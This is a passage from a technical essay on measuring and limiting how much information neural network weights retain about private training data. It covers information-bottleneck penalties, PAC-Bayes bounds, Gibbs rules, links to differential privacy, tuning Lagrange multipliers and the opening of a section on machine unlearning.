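2. Multiply the means by them, run the noisy network on the batch, and scale the batch's loss up to the size of the full training set.
3. Add β times −½ Σ ln α.
4. Backpropagate, which means computing how the total responds to a small change in each ŵ and each α. This is possible because the randomness comes from a fixed distribution, so each noisy weight is a smooth function of its ŵ and α.
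5. Change every ŵ and α slightly in the direction that reduces the total.

The penalty pushes up the noise level α of every weight, but the loss keeps α low for weights whose exact values matter to the predictions, so the other weights become noisy.

If a whole batch shares one set of noisy weights, the gradient estimates are erratic, because a larger batch does not average the shared noise away. Drawing a separate set for each example takes a lot of computation. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons needs a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues observed that if the noise in the weights is Gaussian, each neuron's total input is Gaussian too. Their method draws that total directly, which takes 1,000 random numbers per example and gives less erratic gradient estimates. Achille and Soatto optimised their networks in a similar way, and found that training was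 more stable if all the weights in one filter (a small group that the network applies across the whole image) shared a noise level.

### Random labels and real ones

To learn a random label with ten possible values, the weights must gain at least ln 10 = 2.30 nats of information about it. Learning it lowers the loss by 2.30 nats and raises the penalty by 2.30β. The best solution under the penalised loss is therefore to memorise every label if β is below 1 and none if β is above 1, regardless of the size of the training set.

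Achille and Soatto tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. They trained a small version of AlexNet, an image classifier, for 360 passes through the data with no other protection against overfitting. For various training set sizes, the network switched sharply from fitting the labels to ignoring them near β = 1. They then trained three architectures on 10,000 random labels, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100, and all three switched at a similar value, a little below 1.

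A second measurement may explain why the switch came early. With β at 0.1 and 30,000 images, Achille and Soatto corrupted a growing share of the labels and computed the penalty after training. The penalty was about 3 nats per image higher with entirely random labels than with real ones, somewhat more than the 2.30 needed to memorise a random label. If memorising a label adds 3 nats to the penalty, it stops lowering the overall objective at β = 2.30/3, or about 0.77.

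With real labels, the network could still overfit if β was below 1, but it fitted the data without overfitting over a wide range of values above 1, and accuracy on new images was highest near β = 1. In Achille and Soatto's interpretation, the information needed to fit random labels grows linearly with the number of images, while that needed for real labels levels off at a value that depends on the dataset, because there is a limited amount to learn about the source. The levelling off is encouraging for privacy, since it means a network can learn a task from many records without storing something new about each one. However, the experiments measured only accuracy and the size of the penalty, and did not include attacks to test what the networks revealed.

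### Information as the price of precision

This method adds noise during training. Most developers train without it and end up with a single set of weights, for which Shannon's measure gives zero. In later work, Achille and colleagues extended the idea to such models by asking how precisely the weights must be stored. A weight holds little information if a small change to it leaves the loss unchanged, because a rough value would do, and more if the change raises the loss sharply, because the exact value then matters.

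Their definition needs a distribution P over weights, which the developer fixes before seeing the data, and a distribution Q around the finished weights. The information in the weights is KL(Q‖P) for the Q that minimises

expected loss under Q + β · KL(Q‖P).

This has the same form as Achille and Soatto's penalised loss, but here the noise is hypothetical. KL(Q‖P) is the length of a code for the weights, and β sets how much loss one accepts for a shorter code. At β = 1, the sum is the length of a message containing both the training labels and the weights, a result that goes back to Hinton and Van Camp. This interpretation is strained for large networks, because a code for millions of weights is far longer than a list of the labels.

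Particular choices of P and Q give older measures. If P is q(W), the expected information is Shannon's I(W;D). If P and Q are both Gaussian, the information depends on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. For a network that classifies most of its training examples correctly, this curvature is close to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predictions change with small changes in the weights.

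The calculation is simple for a single weight. Let its trained value be w, let P be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let the loss near w rise like ½c(W − w)², where c is the curvature. The best Q is a Gaussian around w with variance

v = β / (c + β/s²),

and the information is ½[ln(s²/v) + (v + w²)/s² − 1] nats. With β = 1, s = 1 and w = 0.5, a curvature of 99 gives 1.93 nats. A curvature of 9,999 gives 4.23 nats, because the weight now needs one more decimal digit.

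A solution in a flat region of the loss, where curvature is low, therefore holds less information in this sense than one in a sharp valley. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates the gradient from a small batch at each step, and the resulting noise tends to push the weights out of sharp valleys. Achille and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data. Smaller batches led to much lower Fisher information. Training on fewer of the ten classes also lowered it, as expected if Fisher information reflects how much there was to learn.

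Curvature can't show how much the weights retain about a record unless one also knows how far that record moves them. Achille and colleagues argue that Shannon information depends on both. It is low if changing the dataset moves the final weights only a short distance compared with the width of the loss valley. They trained a network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, then replaced one training image and trained again with the same random seed. The two sets of final weights were close together relative to the curvature. This was a single replacement on an easy task, so the result may not hold for atypical records, such as those of a hospital's most unusual patients, whose privacy would concern the hospital most.

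### The PAC-Bayes information bottleneck

The same penalised loss also appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data of a predictor whose weights come from a distribution. One of its results applies to losses between 0 and 1, any prior fixed in advance and any β above ½. Averaged over datasets,

test loss ≤ [average training loss + (β/N) · KL(q(W|D)‖p(W))] / (1 − 1/(2β)).

Multiplying the numerator by N gives the summed loss plus β times the penalty. This is the penalised loss, so minimising it also minimises an upper bound on the test loss.

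Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, made this the basis of a method for larger networks. They use the average training loss, so their β corresponds to Nβ in the summed convention. To estimate I(W;D), they assume that the prior and the distribution of the trained weights are both Gaussian and have the same shape. The only part of the divergence that then varies is the distance between the two centres, measured against how much the weights would normally vary from one dataset to another. Finding that variation directly would mean training many times on resampled data. Wang and colleagues avoid this with influence functions, which approximate how the weights would move if some examples counted for more or less. The estimate becomes

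(N/T) Σ (Δ · g)²,

where Δ is the change from the prior's centre to the trained weights, g is the gradient of the loss on one batch, and the sum runs over T batches. Each term needs only one product of two vectors, so the method never has to store the enormous Fisher matrix.

When Wang and colleagues trained a small network to read MNIST digits, the estimate rose quickly and then fell slowly, whichever of four kinds of neuron they used. The estimate also followed the gap between training and test accuracy as they varied the network's width and the batch size. Both the estimate and the gap were smallest at a batch size of 16. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose as they corrupted more of the labels.

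One of their results does not fit this pattern. The estimate fell when they trained on growing amounts of CIFAR-10 data with random labels. They explain that training accuracy fell too, which narrowed the gap to test accuracy, but also say the network still nearly fitted the labels. If so, the true information in the weights must have risen, since fitting twice as many random labels takes about twice as many bits. Their estimate seems to track overfitting better than it tracks the amount of information stored. That suits their purpose of explaining generalisation but is a serious weakness in a measure of leakage.

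Wang and colleagues also train with the estimate as a penalty. The distribution of weights that minimises the penalised loss is a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a set of weights falls exponentially as its loss rises. They sample from it approximately by adding Gaussian noise to every training step. With VGG, a large image network, this raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.0% to 80.2%, compared with 79.0% for dropout. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 56.5%. On a dataset of house numbers the gain was 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

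### The penalty as a privacy tool

A hospital could not use the figure from Achille and Soatto's method to state how many bits its model leaks, because the method uses a log-uniform prior. This prior spreads probability evenly over infinitely many orders of magnitude, so its total is infinite and the constant C in the penalty can take any value. The sum −½ Σ ln α is zero when every α is 1 and negative when there is more noise, but an amount of information cannot be negative. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the prior also makes their limit on test error vacuous.

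The constant cancels when comparing two networks of the same size, so the penalty can be used to rank them. It can't be used to rank networks of different sizes, because every extra weight adds another arbitrary constant. Even for networks of the same size, the ranking applies only to the upper bounds, and the network with the smaller upper bound could leak more.

A proper prior, whose probabilities add up to one, removes the constant but can leave a very loose bound. Achille and colleagues built a toy model whose Shannon information they could also estimate. Its one weight had to encode the mean of a dataset of 100 numbers. The Shannon information was about 4 nats, while the best Gaussian prior gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, or 58 to 72 bits for each number in the dataset. Computers commonly store a number in 64 bits, so a privacy certificate based on the Gaussian figure could hardly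 rule out that the model had kept the entire dataset, even though it had kept little more than the mean.

Theorists can calculate tighter estimates for some idealised networks. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) analytically approximates the mutual information between data and weights. If each weight in the first layer is either +1 or −1, the information per weight cannot exceed ln 2 nats, or one bit, and it approaches that limit as the amount of data grows. Real networks are harder to analyse this way, and Harutyunyan's dissertation describes defining and measuring the information in their weights as an open challenge.

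Each of these bounds also depends on noise that a developer might leave out of the released weights. If a hospital trains with noisy weights and then publishes the means ŵ, it in effect sets every α to zero, which makes the penalty infinite. To keep the bound, it would have to publish a single random draw of the weights and keep both the means and the noise levels secret. Achille and colleagues stress that, for ordinary finished models, their Q is an arbitrary choice of code. KL(Q‖P) therefore describes weights that nobody has released, as does the divergence Harutyunyan gets by adding noise.

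Even if the information in the weights could be estimated perfectly, the penalty would treat a nat about liver disease the same as a nat about a patient's name. The model keeps the information that lowers the loss most per nat, which depends largely on repetition. Suppose that a language model needs s nats to store a name that it cannot guess from the context, and that the name recurs in the same context k times in the training data. Storing the name adds βs to the objective through the penalty and lowers the loss by about ks, so the model benefits from storing it if k is greater than β. With β at 5, the model would not store the name of a patient who appears in one note, but it would store the name of a patient with ten admissions or a doctor who signed hundreds of reports. Medical knowledge recurs in thousands of records, so it survives at a much larger β. This is a rough calculation for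 an ideal learner, but it indicates that the penalty best protects people who appear once.

The calculation also assumes that the private detail is useless for other patients. If it is useful, the network can keep it despite the penalty. Achille and Soatto trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, then trained another network to reconstruct each photograph from the first one's internal activity. As they raised β, the reconstructed backgrounds and hairstyles became random, but hair colour, sex and expression remained. These photographs were inputs to the finished network, so the test doesn't measure what the weights reveal about training data. It does show that the penalty filters details by how useful they are to the task, regardless of how sensitive they are.

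Mukherjee (2019), in *General Information Bottleneck Objectives and their Applications to Machine Learning*, sets out a split that comes closer to what privacy needs. Let F be future data from the same source. The weights depend on F only through the source and the training data, so the chain rule gives

I(W;D) = I(W;F) + I(W;D|F).

I(W;F) is the information in the weights that also applies to future cases. I(W;D|F) is the information specific to the training set, including details of individual patients. An objective could penalise only I(W;D|F). Mukherjee, building on earlier work by Alemi, derives computable bounds for objectives of this family. But such an objective would not penalise information that recurs in future cases, such as a hereditary illness that future patients share with past ones.

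Harutyunyan and colleagues penalise one part of the data, the labels. They use the chain rule

I(W;D) = I(W;x) + I(W;y|x)

and charge only for I(W;y|x), the information about the labels that the inputs do not already supply. The labels can reach the weights only through the gradients, the signals that update the weights during training, so the information about labels in the full sequence of gradients is an upper limit on what the weights hold. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a second network to predict each gradient without seeing the labels. The worse its predictions, the more the gradients may reveal about the labels, and this shortfall is the penalty. They need to control only the gradient at the last layer, because backpropagation through the earlier layers makes no further use of the labels.

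This penalty would suit a hospital where only the diagnoses are secret, since I(W;y|x) measures leakage to an attacker who already has a patient's notes and wants the diagnosis. It would have done little for the patients in Munich. Their names appeared only in the input text, so leaking them counts toward I(W;x), which this term does not penalise.

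## Loss thresholds and Lagrange multipliers

A fixed β sets a price for information, but few developers know what a nat of leakage should cost. They are more likely to know how accurate the model has to be. The constrained problem starts from that figure:

minimise I(W;D_p) subject to E[L(W,D)] ≤ ℓ.

L(w,d) is the average loss of weights w over the n records in dataset d, and ℓ is the loss threshold. The developer chooses the training rule P(W|D). The expectation is over the datasets that might have arisen and the randomness in training.

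Three papers on learning theory rather than privacy state a version of this problem for trained weights, with all the data protected. *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) minimises I(W;D) under a loss threshold as a proxy for the harder problem of minimising the gap between population and training loss. *Quantifying the effect of representations on task complexity* (2019) scores a task by how much information the weights need to reach a set performance. It equates that information with the average KL penalty, but the two are equal only if the prior is the weights' average distribution. *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Bounds on Generalization Error for Distributed Learning* (2022) uses a relative threshold, which limits the distortion between the compressed weights and those of an existing algorithm.

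The 2021 paper describes its threshold as a limit on population loss, but its formula caps the training loss. This mismatch does little harm if all the data are protected, because Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap between the two losses shrinks as I(W;D) does. But if only the names are protected, the weights may memorise the clinical notes, in which case the training loss is a poor guide to the loss on new patients. A developer who protects only the names should therefore measure the loss on records outside the training set.

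### The trade-off curve and its slope

Let I*(ℓ) be the smallest leakage that any training rule can achieve at threshold ℓ. It cannot rise as ℓ rises, because a looser threshold only adds options. The curve is also convex. Suppose one rule has an expected loss of 0.1 and another 0.3. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.2 and leaks at most the average of what the two rules leak, even if the result of the toss is public. The curve therefore cannot rise above the straight line between any two of its points.

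To get from the constrained problem to a penalised one, pick a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and find the rule that minimises

I(W;D_p) + λ·E[L(W,D)].

Call its leakage I₀ and its loss L₀. Any other rule, with leakage I₁ and loss L₁, must have a sum at least as large, so

I₁ ≥ I₀ + λ(L₀ − L₁).

If the other rule is at least as accurate, then L₁ ≤ L₀ and therefore I₁ ≥ I₀. The penalised solution thus leaks the least of all rules that are at least as accurate, so it solves the constrained problem for ℓ = L₀. Dividing the sum by λ gives the usual objective, loss plus β times information, with β = 1/λ. Since L is an average here, the same rule has a multiplier of λ/n when the loss is a sum over the n records.

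The inequality describes a line through (L₀, I₀) with slope −λ, and no rule lies below that line. The multiplier λ is therefore the steepness of the trade-off curve at that point, or the number of nats by which leakage increases per unit of loss when the threshold is tightened slightly. Because the curve is convex, every threshold above the lowest achievable loss has such a line, although two thresholds can share one.

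Sometimes the threshold has no effect. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend Lagrange's method to inequalities, require that

λ·(E[L(W,D)] − ℓ) = 0.

Either the loss equals the threshold ℓ or λ is zero. λ is zero if some training rule that leaks nothing already meets the threshold. When all the data are protected, such a rule chooses the weights without using the data. When only the names are protected and the notes give no clue to them, the rule can be ordinary training on the notes with the names removed. A developer who finds λ = 0 needs no leakage penalty. λ can grow without limit as ℓ approaches the lowest achievable loss, and if ℓ is below that loss, the problem has no solution.

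Each constraint has its own multiplier, and some multipliers may be zero. *A Cautionary Tale* (2023) considers a defence that protects both the training records and a separate reference dataset by capping how far the loss on each may fall below the population loss. According to the paper, only the stricter cap should bind at the optimum. The other cap would then have a multiplier of zero, and loosening it would not improve accuracy.

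### The optimal rule when all the data are protected

If every record is protected, the leakage is I(W;D), and the best rule has an explicit form. Start with a fixed distribution P(w) over weights. The average of KL(q(W|d)‖P) over datasets is an upper bound on I(W;D), so replace the leakage with this bound and treat each dataset d separately:

minimise KL(q(W|d)‖P) + λ·E_q[L(W,d)].

Now define the Gibbs distribution

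g(w|d) = P(w)·exp(−λL(w,d)) / Z(d),

where Z(d) is the sum of P(w)·exp(−λL(w,d)) over all w, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

λL(w,d) = ln P(w) − ln g(w|d) − ln Z(d).

Substituting this into the objective cancels P and leaves

KL(q(W|d)‖g(W|d)) − ln Z(d).

The second term does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q = g, so the Gibbs distribution g is optimal. It multiplies the probability P assigns to each set of weights by e^(−λ × loss) and normalizes the result. At λ = 0 it equals P, and as λ grows it concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss.

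The bound equals I(W;D) only if P is the average of g over all datasets, and g itself depends on P. If the probability of every dataset were known, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm could find both by computing g from P, replacing P with the average of g, and repeating. Neither step can increase the objective. Nobody knows these probabilities for real training data, so Xu and Raginsky fix P in advance. The solution then needs only the dataset in hand, but the rule no longer minimises the leakage itself.

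Fixing P does give the developer a ceiling to compute. A rule that ignored the data and drew its weights from P would have zero divergence, and the Gibbs rule does at least as well on the penalised sum. It follows that

KL(g(W|d)‖P) ≤ λ·(E_P[L(W,d)] − E_g[L(W,d)]).

The divergence is at most λ times the reduction in loss. Averaged over datasets, this bound also applies to the leakage, as long as the developer releases a single random draw from g.

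### One secret bit

Suppose the whole dataset is one fair bit S, which records whether a patient has a certain condition. The model W is also one bit and is meant to report S. Its loss is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the threshold is 0.1.

Once you know W, learning S is the same as learning whether W is wrong. The remaining uncertainty H(S|W) is therefore at most the entropy of the error, which is at most h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. So

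I(W;S) ≥ 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

A rule that reports S correctly 90% of the time and flips it otherwise leaks exactly this much, so it is optimal. This rule is called randomised response, and pollsters use it to ask about sensitive behaviour. Each respondent gives a false answer with a known probability, so no single answer proves what that person did.

The Gibbs formula gives the same rule. By symmetry, P(w) is ½ for both values, so a wrong report is e^(−λ) times as likely as a right one. For a 10% error rate this ratio must be 1/9, so λ = ln 9, or about 2.2. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Here, changing the secret changes the probability of a report by a factor of at most nine, so the DP parameter ε is also ln 9.

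*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the same guarantee in terms of an attacker's mistakes.

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* gives the condition that the false alarm rate plus e^ε times the miss rate must be at least 1. An attacker who takes the one-bit model's output as true has a 10% rate of each error. With e^ε = 9, the sum is 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1, which is the minimum allowed.

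Raising the threshold to 0.2 lowers the minimum leakage to 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits and both λ and ε to ln 4. The same formulas give the rest of the curve.

| Error threshold | Minimum leakage (bits) | λ, also the DP parameter ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | ln 19 ≈ 2.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.119 | ln 2.33 ≈ 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier gives the approximate effect of a small change in the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 should reduce the information the model must retain by about 0.01 × 2.2 = 0.022 nats, or 0.032 bits. The exact reduction is 0.031 bits. At a threshold of 0.5 the constraint stops binding, because a model that always reports 0 is wrong only half the time.

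A badly chosen P(w) raises the error and makes the rule leak more than that error rate requires. If the developer keeps λ = ln 9 but fixes P so that a report of 1 has 80% probability, the Gibbs rule is wrong 3% of the time when the secret is 1 and 31% of the time when it is 0. The average error is 16.7%, well over the threshold. The rule leaks 0.408 bits, when 0.348 would be enough at that error rate, and its DP parameter rises to 3.2. A developer who fixes P therefore has to find λ by measuring the loss.

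### Protecting only part of the data

When D consists of protected data D_p and useful data D_u, information about D_u is free, and the Gibbs formula no longer applies. Setting the derivative of the penalised sum to zero gives, for every w that the rule can output on dataset d,

ln [q(w|d_p)/q(w)] + λL(w,d) = a constant that depends only on d.

The first term contains q(w|d_p), the distribution of the weights averaged over all the useful data that could accompany d_p, and not q(w|d), the rule's distribution on the actual dataset. Randomness in the useful data can therefore hide the protected part, so a deterministic rule can be optimal. For instance, a model that always reports correctly whether two fair coins match leaks nothing about either coin alone.

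If the developer minimises the conditional leakage, I(W;D_p|D_u), instead, the Gibbs form returns:

g(w|d) ∝ P(w|d_u)·exp(−λL(w,d)).

The earlier proof applies separately to each value of d_u. The prior may now depend on the useful data, so a developer can train on those data without a penalty, centre the prior on the result, and penalise only the changes that the protected data cause. This should give a much tighter bound than a prior chosen without using the useful data.

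*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) offers a way to handle the unconditional leakage without estimating it directly. The paper concerns released data, but its step carries over to weights. If the developer asks for a certain amount of I(W;D_u|D_p) instead of a low loss, the penalised objective is

I(W;D_p) − λ·I(W;D_u|D_p).

By the chain rule this equals

I(W;D) − (λ + 1)·I(W;D_u|D_p).

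The objective now contains the total information in the weights, which has known upper bounds. It penalizes all of this information, then subtracts the useful part and a further λ for each useful nat. The useful part still needs a lower bound, and a poor one would cause the objective to penalize useful knowledge as leakage.

### Rate-distortion theory and differential privacy

When all the data is protected, the constrained problem belongs to rate-distortion theory, Shannon's study of how few bits can describe a source if the description may contain a given amount of error. Here the dataset is the source, the weights are the description and the loss is the error. Mir's *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2013) uses this framework to show that the description with the fewest bits also satisfies differential privacy at some level. The one-bit model is the smallest case.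 *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*, a 2022 survey, lists several later treatments of DP as a compression problem.

Mir left open how close that level of privacy is to the best possible. Wang, Ying and Zhang (2014), in *On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy*, answered the question for a database of n rows, each with m possible values, whose owner publishes a noisy copy with at most D wrong rows on average. If all databases are equally likely, the copy that leaks the fewest bits also has the smallest possible DP parameter,

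ε = ln(n/D − 1) + ln(m − 1).

For a database of one row with two possible values and an error limit of D = 0.1, ε is again ln 9. In the proof, this ε is the Lagrange multiplier on the error limit. If some databases are likelier than others, minimising leakage can conflict with minimising the DP parameter. The rule that minimises leakage then has a DP parameter up to ε_X above the smallest achievable, where ε_X is the largest log-ratio between the probabilities of two databases that differ in one row.

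Minimising average leakage can give weaker protection to patients who have a rare condition. Suppose 1% of patients have the condition and the threshold is an error rate of 0.5%. The rule that leaks least on average reports about half of the true cases and almost never reports a false one. It leaks 0.035 bits on average, but a positive report raises the probability of the condition from 1% to 99.5%, and the DP parameter is 9.9. Randomised response with a flip probability of 0.5% has the same error rate and leaks more on average, 0.066 bits, but its DP parameter is only 5.3.

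A trained model, unlike a published noisy database, does not need to reproduce each row. Under the Gibbs rule with a fixed P and a loss between 0 and 1 on each record, replacing one record changes the average loss L by at most 1/n, which changes exp(−λL) by a factor of at most e^(λ/n). The normalising sum Z changes by at most the same factor, so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2λ/n). As Xu and Raginsky note, the Gibbs algorithm is therefore (2λ/n)-DP. For the one-bit model, this general formula gives 2 ln 9, twice the true value, because the symmetry of P keeps Z constant in that model.

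They also bound the cost in accuracy. If the developer picks from k candidate models with equal prior probability, the expected population loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

(ln k)/λ + λ/(2n).

With a million candidates and 10,000 records, the bound is smallest at λ ≈ 526, where the excess loss is at most 0.053 and the DP parameter is about 0.1. For a network of eight billion 16-bit weights, with equal prior probability on every setting, the smallest value of the bound is over 4,000, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. A prior that favours low-loss weights would lower the bound, and a developer could build one from public data.

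The DP guarantee also requires an exact draw from the Gibbs distribution. A computer can do this for a million candidates by calculating every loss and sampling directly. For a large network, the developer has to rely on noisy training steps that approach the Gibbs distribution, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to the model those steps produce.

### Curves with straight segments

A developer might trace the whole trade-off curve by training with many values of the multiplier and plotting the results. This works for the one-bit model because its curve has a different slope at every point. On a straight segment, all the points share one slope, so they are all optimal for the same multiplier, and no other multiplier yields a point inside the segment.

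Straight segments are common. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, treat the case where the target Y is a function of the input X, as when each image has exactly one correct label. The best compressed version T then satisfies I(T;Y) = I(T;X) until it holds all of Y's entropy, after which more information about X adds nothing. On the rising part, the penalised objective is

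I(T;Y) − β·I(T;X) = (1 − β)·I(T;X).

If β is between 0 and 1, the best choice is the corner, where T holds exactly the label. If β is above 1, the best T is a constant. At β = 1, every point on the rising part is equally good.

The same thing happens with weights that store random labels. Each nat stored removes one nat of summed loss, so the curve is a straight line with slope −1, which explains the abrupt switch that Achille and Soatto saw near β = 1. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) finds a similar line when it plots loss against model complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program for the model. Once the model has captured the structure of the task, each further bit of complexity removes only one bit of loss, as it would if the model stored the labels.

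The remedy is to penalise a curved function of the information. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues prove that any increasing, strictly convex function u will do, so the objective becomes

I(T;Y) − β·u(I(T;X)).

If u is the square function, the objective on the rising part of the curve is r − βr², where r is the information retained. This peaks at r = 1/(2β), so to retain 2 bits about an image of a handwritten digit, whose label has 3.32 bits of entropy, the developer sets β to 0.25. In general, the right β is the slope of the curve divided by the derivative of u, both taken at the desired point, so a developer who knows the shape of the curve needs only one training run.

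Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues tested these objectives on handwritten digits. The trained networks reached intermediate points on the curve, and the results roughly followed the theory. However, as β rose, the information retained dropped in jumps. The networks had grouped the images into clusters, ten at full performance and fewer below it, and the researchers had no proof of why this happens.

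They also tried the penalty β·exp(η(I(T;X) − r)), which is tiny while the information is below a target r and enormous above it. With η = 200 and a target of 2 bits, training ended close to the target for a range of β values. Results were similar with a target of 16 bits on a set of questions sorted by type. A penalty this steep is nearly a threshold on information. These tests measured information in a representation of the input, not in the weights, but the argument depends only on the shape of the curve.

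A related problem arises when choosing from a short list of training procedures. Suppose A leaks nothing and has a loss of 0.5, B leaks 6 nats and has a loss of 0.3, and C leaks 10 nats and has a loss of 0.1. The sum of leakage and λ times loss is smallest for A if λ is below 25 and for C if it is above, so no multiplier selects B. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) describes the minimum of the sum as a piecewise linear function of the multiplier, in which each piece corresponds to one level of complexity and levels like B's never appear.

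Tossing a coin between A and C gives an expected loss of 0.3 with at most 5 nats of leakage, which looks better than B. But a hospital releases only one model, and that model would have a loss of either 0.5 or 0.1. If the released model must have a loss of at most 0.3, B is the right choice. The hospital should then apply the threshold to each finished model, because a threshold on the expected loss would allow the coin toss.

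### What to fix in advance

A fixed penalty is the simplest option because it takes one training run, but it controls neither the leakage nor the loss. With λ = ln 9, the best rule for a fair secret bit leaks 0.531 bits and has a 10% error rate. For the condition that affects 1% of patients, the best rule at the same λ always reports that the patient is healthy, so it leaks nothing and misses every case. A multiplier that suits one dataset can therefore be wrong for another.

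With a threshold on information instead, the developer minimises the loss subject to I(W;D_p) ≤ R. This suits an organisation with a fixed privacy budget. When all the data is protected, the lowest loss at each budget is what *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) calls the structure function of a task. Each further reduction of the same size in the loss needs more information than the last. However, the developer can only enforce the cap on an estimate of the information. If the estimate is an upper bound a thousand times too high, as the Gaussian bound was for Achille and colleagues' toy model, a cap of 10 nats allows only 0.01 nats of real information, and the model learns almost nothing.

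Not every threshold on information protects privacy. Mukherjee (2019), in *Machine Learning using the Variational Predictive Information Bottleneck with a Validation Set*, maximises the information that the weights hold about future data, subject to a minimum amount, I₀, about the training data:

maximise I(W;F) subject to I(W;D) ≥ I₀.

An earlier version by Alemi required I(W;D) to equal I₀, which left the sign of the multiplier undetermined. If I(W;D) only has to be at least I₀, the multiplier μ cannot be negative, and it is zero when I(W;D) exceeds I₀. After Mukherjee replaces the information terms with computable bounds, setting μ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, which is the Gibbs distribution with a multiplier of 1 on the summed log-loss. A second version adds a minimum for information about a validation set. Because all these constraints are minimums, a model that stored the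 entire training set would satisfy them. It would also solve the original problem, before the bounds are substituted, since no function of the training data can predict future data better than the training data themselves.

An advantage of constraining loss is that the developer can measure it, at least on a sample of new records. The method minimises leakage subject to the loss threshold, but the remaining leakage could still be large if the task requires it. A developer who sets a stricter threshold than the application needs, perhaps out of habit, also adds leakage unnecessarily. For example, tightening the one-bit model's error limit from 10% to 5% adds 0.183 bits.

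Zero leakage calls for a hard constraint, because no finite multiplier on leakage achieves it in general. In the one-bit model, an error rate of 0.5 − a leaks about 2a² nats when a is small. A small gain in accuracy therefore adds very little leakage, and the optimum leaks some information at every positive λ. Zhong and colleagues therefore write the zero-leakage condition as linear equations that the release rule must satisfy, and use a multiplier only to balance compression against usefulness.

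### Raising the multiplier during training

To meet a loss threshold, the developer has to find the right λ. Let F(λ) be the smallest value of the penalised sum at a given λ. Any rule that meets the threshold has a leakage of at least F(λ) − λℓ, since its loss is at most ℓ. The best of these lower bounds is

max over λ ≥ 0 of [F(λ) − λℓ],

and because the trade-off curve is convex, this maximum equals I*(ℓ) for every threshold above the lowest achievable loss. The bracket's slope with respect to λ is the current loss minus ℓ, so a developer can climb towards the maximum just by measuring the loss. This is dual ascent:

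1. Start with λ at zero or some small value.
2. Train to minimise the information penalty plus λ times the loss.
3. Measure the expected loss.
4. Add a step size times (measured loss − ℓ) to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss meets the threshold and λ settles.

While the loss exceeds the threshold, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. When the loss is below the threshold, λ falls and the penalty removes more information. If the loss settles below the threshold, λ ends at zero.

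For the one-bit model with ℓ = 0.1, the best rule at each λ has an error rate of 1/(1 + e^λ). Starting from zero with a step size of 5, the multiplier rises to 2.00, 2.10, 2.14 and 2.17, approaching 2.20, while the error falls from 50% to 11.9%, 10.9% and 10.5%. The error stays above the 10% threshold at each of these steps, so a developer who must not exceed it should aim a little lower. If the step size is too large, λ overshoots and swings back and forth.

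Training a network to completion in step 2 takes a lot of computation, so a developer might instead update λ every few batches. The theory no longer guarantees the answer in that case. Even full training can stop at a poor solution, because the problem is convex in the training rule but not in a network's weights. The final multiplier is therefore only a rough estimate of the slope of the true curve.

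Straight segments of the trade-off curve are a problem here too. With random labels, λ hovers around its critical value while the model alternates between memorising nearly everything and nearly nothing. The average loss over the rounds meets the threshold, but the last model's loss may not. One fix is to add a penalty on the squared violation, which makes an intermediate point the only optimum. Researchers use this variant, called an augmented Lagrangian, to remove selected training data from trained models.

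Finally, the search for λ can leak information, because each update depends on a loss measured on private records. Xu and Raginsky show that when several algorithms run in sequence on one dataset, the information in the final output is at most the sum of what each step adds. If the developer retrains from scratch in each round, only λ passes from one round to the next. Rounding it to one of 100 preset values limits the extra information to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The (2λ/n)-DP guarantee assumes λ was fixed in advance, so it does not cover a λ tuned on the same records.

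## Removing a chosen part of the training data

The objectives so far limit leakage while a model trains. But a patient may ask the hospital to delete their record years later, as data-protection law sometimes entitles them to, after the model has been trained on it. The developer can divide the training set D into a forget set D_f, the records whose influence must be removed, and a retain set D_r, the rest. The objective then treats D_f as the protected data and D_r as the useful data.

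Retraining from scratch on D_r removes the influence of the deleted data exactly, but each request then takes as much computation as the original training. Machine unlearning aims for nearly the same result with less computation. Information-theoretic work on unlearning starts from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019). Its procedure, called scrubbing, takes the trained weights w and returns altered weights S(w), usually with random noise added. Scrubbing is designed to protect against a white-box attacker, who can inspect the weights.

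The definition compares the scrubbed weights with those of a reference model that never saw the forget set. Let S₀(w) be the reference weights, trained on D_r alone and perhaps with noise of their own. Scrubbing is perfect if

KL(P(S(w)|D) ‖ P(S₀(w)|D_r)) = 0.

The reference procedure S₀ must not use D_f. Otherwise a developer could leave the weights unchanged, define the reference as a model freshly trained on all of D, and get a perfect score of zero.

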